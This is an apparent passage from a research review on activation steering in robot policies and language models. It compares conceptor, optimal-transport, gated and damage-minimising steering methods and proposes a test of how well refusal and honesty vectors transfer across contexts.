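The closest test of directed overlap comes from robot policies, models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded a policy's activations on 15 training runs per task and separated the successes from the failures. For each group they computed a conceptor, a matrix that preserves directions in which activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. A direction with variance λ gets the weight λ/(λ + c), where c is a constant, so the weights lie between 0 and 1.

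COAST multiplies activations by a matrix that favors directions found in successes but not in failures. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten household tasks, it raised one policy's success rate from 43% to 80%. Adding a difference-of-means vector instead raised the rate only to 47%.

They then fitted the method on one task, applied it to another and compared the improvement with

failure containment = tr(C_S C_T) / tr(C_S²)

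where C_S and C_T are the failure conceptors of the source and target tasks. The correlation was 0.30 across the 90 ordered pairs of LIBERO tasks and 0.49 across the 42 pairs from RoboCasa, a harder kitchen benchmark. Containment therefore accounts for 9% and 24% of the variation in improvement. The same measure for successes had no clear relationship with transfer.

Which context is the source and which is the target plausibly matters, because COAST suppresses the source's failure directions. If the source's failures vary in one direction and the target's in three, including that one, failure containment is 1. Everything COAST suppresses is then relevant to the target, but two of the target's failure directions remain. With the roles swapped, failure containment is 1/3, and COAST suppresses the target's only failure direction along with two others that the target may need. A low value is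 therefore a warning about side effects, not incomplete benefit. Showing that this asymmetry matters in practice would require comparing failure containment with a symmetric measure on the same pairs.

These correlations should be treated with caution for three reasons. First, this version of containment requires target runs labeled as successes or failures, because they are needed to compute the target's failure conceptor. Second, the pairs share tasks, so 90 pairs are much less informative than 90 independent experiments. Third, some of the reported improvements are impossible given the success rates reported elsewhere in the paper. One LIBERO task has an unsteered success rate of 60% and a best transfer gain of 80 percentage points, which would imply a steered success rate of 140%. The transfer runs may have used a different baseline, but it is unclear which one.

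### Grading a shift by how tasks are related

A developer can also judge how severe a shift is without calculating a distance. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, did this for a method that makes robots move more slowly. DiMaS uses optimal transport to learn how activations from fast movements correspond to those from slow ones, then moves new activations partway toward their slow counterparts. They tested it in four settings:

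1. The same task from new starting positions.
2. New starting positions again, but with the method fitted on many tasks together.
3. New tasks from the same family.
4. Tasks from a different family.

Speed fell significantly in nearly every case, even for unfamiliar tasks. In the larger of two models, the only result that missed the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01 was a transfer to a different family, LIBERO-Goal (p = 0.032), which fits the grading. In the smaller model, however, the only miss was in the mildest setting, also on LIBERO-Goal (p = 0.09).

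The tasks in LIBERO-Goal are unusually varied, and the mildest setting also provided less data for each fit, so the variety of tasks in the target context and the amount of source data can matter as much as how different the two contexts seem. Fitting on many tasks together also gave steadier effects than fitting on one. These results measure whether the intended effect survives, not how much damage steering does, and they come from DiMaS, which is more flexible than adding a fixed vector. Fixed vectors worked inconsistently in the same robots, even though a linear classifier could tell fast activations from slow ones almost perfectly.

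### Gates that decide when to steer

A gate is a diagnostic that runs while the model generates text. It checks each activation and reduces or cancels steering when steering seems unnecessary. In conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, the gate turns steering fully on or off, depending on how closely the activation aligns with a chosen direction.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, varied the strength of steering continuously instead of switching it on or off. Their method, DSAS, trains a classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text, using only 32 sentences of each. The classifier's output, between 0 and 1, multiplies the steering applied to each token.

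The table compares methods for reducing toxic text under the same limits on damage. Perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on exam questions could fall by at most 3%. Each method's result is the percentage of toxic output at its best setting within those limits.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
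| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

DSAS removed more toxicity than ungated steering for a similar loss of ability. CAST did better than ungated steering in the two Qwen models but much worse in Gemma. It hardly changed Gemma's perplexity or exam accuracy, so its gate may rarely have opened there.

In a demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from mentioning bananas. Without a gate, the vector made the model continue a fairy tale with remarks about computer code. With the gate, the model continued the story normally, even with the vector at twice the strength. A gate can therefore prevent severe damage on prompts unrelated to the steered behavior.

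In the toxicity experiment, the researchers trained the classifiers on one toxicity dataset and tested them on another, as well as on Wikipedia and exam questions. These changes are all smaller than moving from chat to an agent. When a DSAS classifier has learned nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5 and the method behaves like ordinary steering at a constant strength. A classifier that is confidently wrong is more dangerous. Suppose its output is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), where x is the activation's position along the detected direction, and all its training data lie between −1 and 1. The output is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5, so the gate is most confident outside the range of its training data. A gate can also fail when contexts look similar, as happened with bias steering in SteeringSafety.

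*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate for each coordinate of the activation. The method steers a coordinate only if it distinguishes unwanted from wanted text and its current value is more likely under the unwanted text. Within a fixed limit on lost ability, toxic output from Gemma-3-4B fell from 6.52% without steering to 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together.

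They also tested a gate based on a one-dimensional version of Mahalanobis distance. It steers a coordinate only if the coordinate's value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for unwanted text. The table shows the results of adding this gate or the likelihood comparison to CAST. Concept scores are percentages of the unsteered score, and lower is better throughout.

| | CAST alone | With distance gate | With likelihood gate |
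|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-4B | 3.70 | 4.52 | 3.06 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-3-1.7B | 3.56 | 2.52 | 2.16 |
| Concept removal, Gemma-3-4B | 64.7 | 61.8 | 46.4 |
| Concept removal, Qwen-3-1.7B | 66.8 | 70.6 | 61.8 |

The distance gate helped in two cases and hurt in two, while the likelihood gate helped in all four. A plausible reason is that wanted and unwanted text often produce overlapping values. A value close to the unwanted average is then poor evidence that a coordinate needs steering, unless that value is also less typical of wanted text.

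### Measuring how much a vector disturbs the model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to make the steering itself less harmful instead of deciding when to apply it. Their method is also called COAST but has no connection with the robot study. It turns each activation toward the target direction by a chosen amount, and among all the ways of doing so it looks for the one that minimizes

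collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ M (x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and M is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily therefore count as more damaging. In Qwen2.5-14B, this quantity had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. At the same success rate for attacks, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with simple addition.

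Unlike the four diagnostics, this measure depends on the vector and its strength, and a developer could compute it on unlabeled target prompts before generating any text. It doesn't detect unfamiliar prompts, though, and the method steers them like any others.

Collateral damage and Mahalanobis distance can rank the same changes in opposite orders of danger. Suppose ordinary activations average zero, with a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. A change of length 1 along the first coordinate has a collateral damage of 4 but a squared Mahalanobis length of only 0.25. Along the second coordinate, the two values are swapped. Both measures increase with steering strength, and so does lost accuracy, so either measure could correlate strongly with lost accuracy in an experiment that mostly varies strength. Comparing vectors of the same length would show which measure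 predicts it better.

### How to test the diagnostics on refusal and honesty vectors

A direct test would need many contexts, because a diagnostic can look accurate on a few pairs by chance. Eight contexts would give 56 ordered pairs. The eight could be a single question in chat, chat with a persona, chat in another language, a ten-turn conversation, a ReAct agent, questions about a long document, a model that reasons before answering, and a game in which players may lie. The game changes what counts as appropriate honesty, so it would test whether the diagnostics miss concept shift.

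In each context, researchers would use difference of means to build three vectors and scale each to length one. They would build a refusal vector from harmful and harmless requests, one honesty vector from true and false answers, and a second honesty vector from instructions to be honest or dishonest. With four models, this makes 672 transfers. A vector that fails to change the behavior it targets in its source context should not count as a safe transfer.

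Researchers would need to measure each vector's effects across a full range of strengths, for example at eight strengths from zero to the point where half of the source outputs are incoherent. They would then test the vector at the same strengths in the target, along with random vectors of the same length. The main outcome would be collapse in the target at the strength that gives half of the full effect in the source. Collapse could mean that the model loses more than half of its unsteered coherent outputs, its benchmark accuracy above chance, or its refusals of harmful requests, unless the vector is meant to reduce refusal. Researchers would have to let outputs run to full length to detect responses that never end. They would also score refusals of harmless requests and agreement with true statements separately to capture smaller side effects.

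Researchers would compute every diagnostic twice, on unsteered target activations and on steered ones, and include Nguyen and colleagues' collateral damage. A diagnostic is worth using only if it improves on cheaper or more obvious predictors:

- steering strength alone;
- the damage the vector caused in its source context;
- the unsteered model's behavior in the target;
- cosine similarity, despite its poor record on side effects;
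- the average gradient on target prompts;
- a trial of the steered model on 20 target prompts.

The trial is the most important comparison, because a developer who can run it safely may not need a forecast.

Accuracy is misleading if collapses are rare. If 5% of the 672 transfers (about 34) collapsed, always predicting safety would be 95% accurate. A better score is the share of collapses the diagnostic detects while raising false alarms on at most 10% (about 64) of the transfers that did not collapse.

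Researchers should hold out whole contexts for testing, because pairs that share a context are not independent. Holding out two of the eight contexts leaves 30 ordered pairs for choosing thresholds and 26 for testing. Holding out one model as well would show whether the thresholds carry over to a new model. Researchers should register their predictions before steering in the held-out contexts, as Pinto did for his failed forecaster. They should also check, for each of the 28 unordered pairs of contexts, whether the diagnostic identifies which direction of transfer does more damage.
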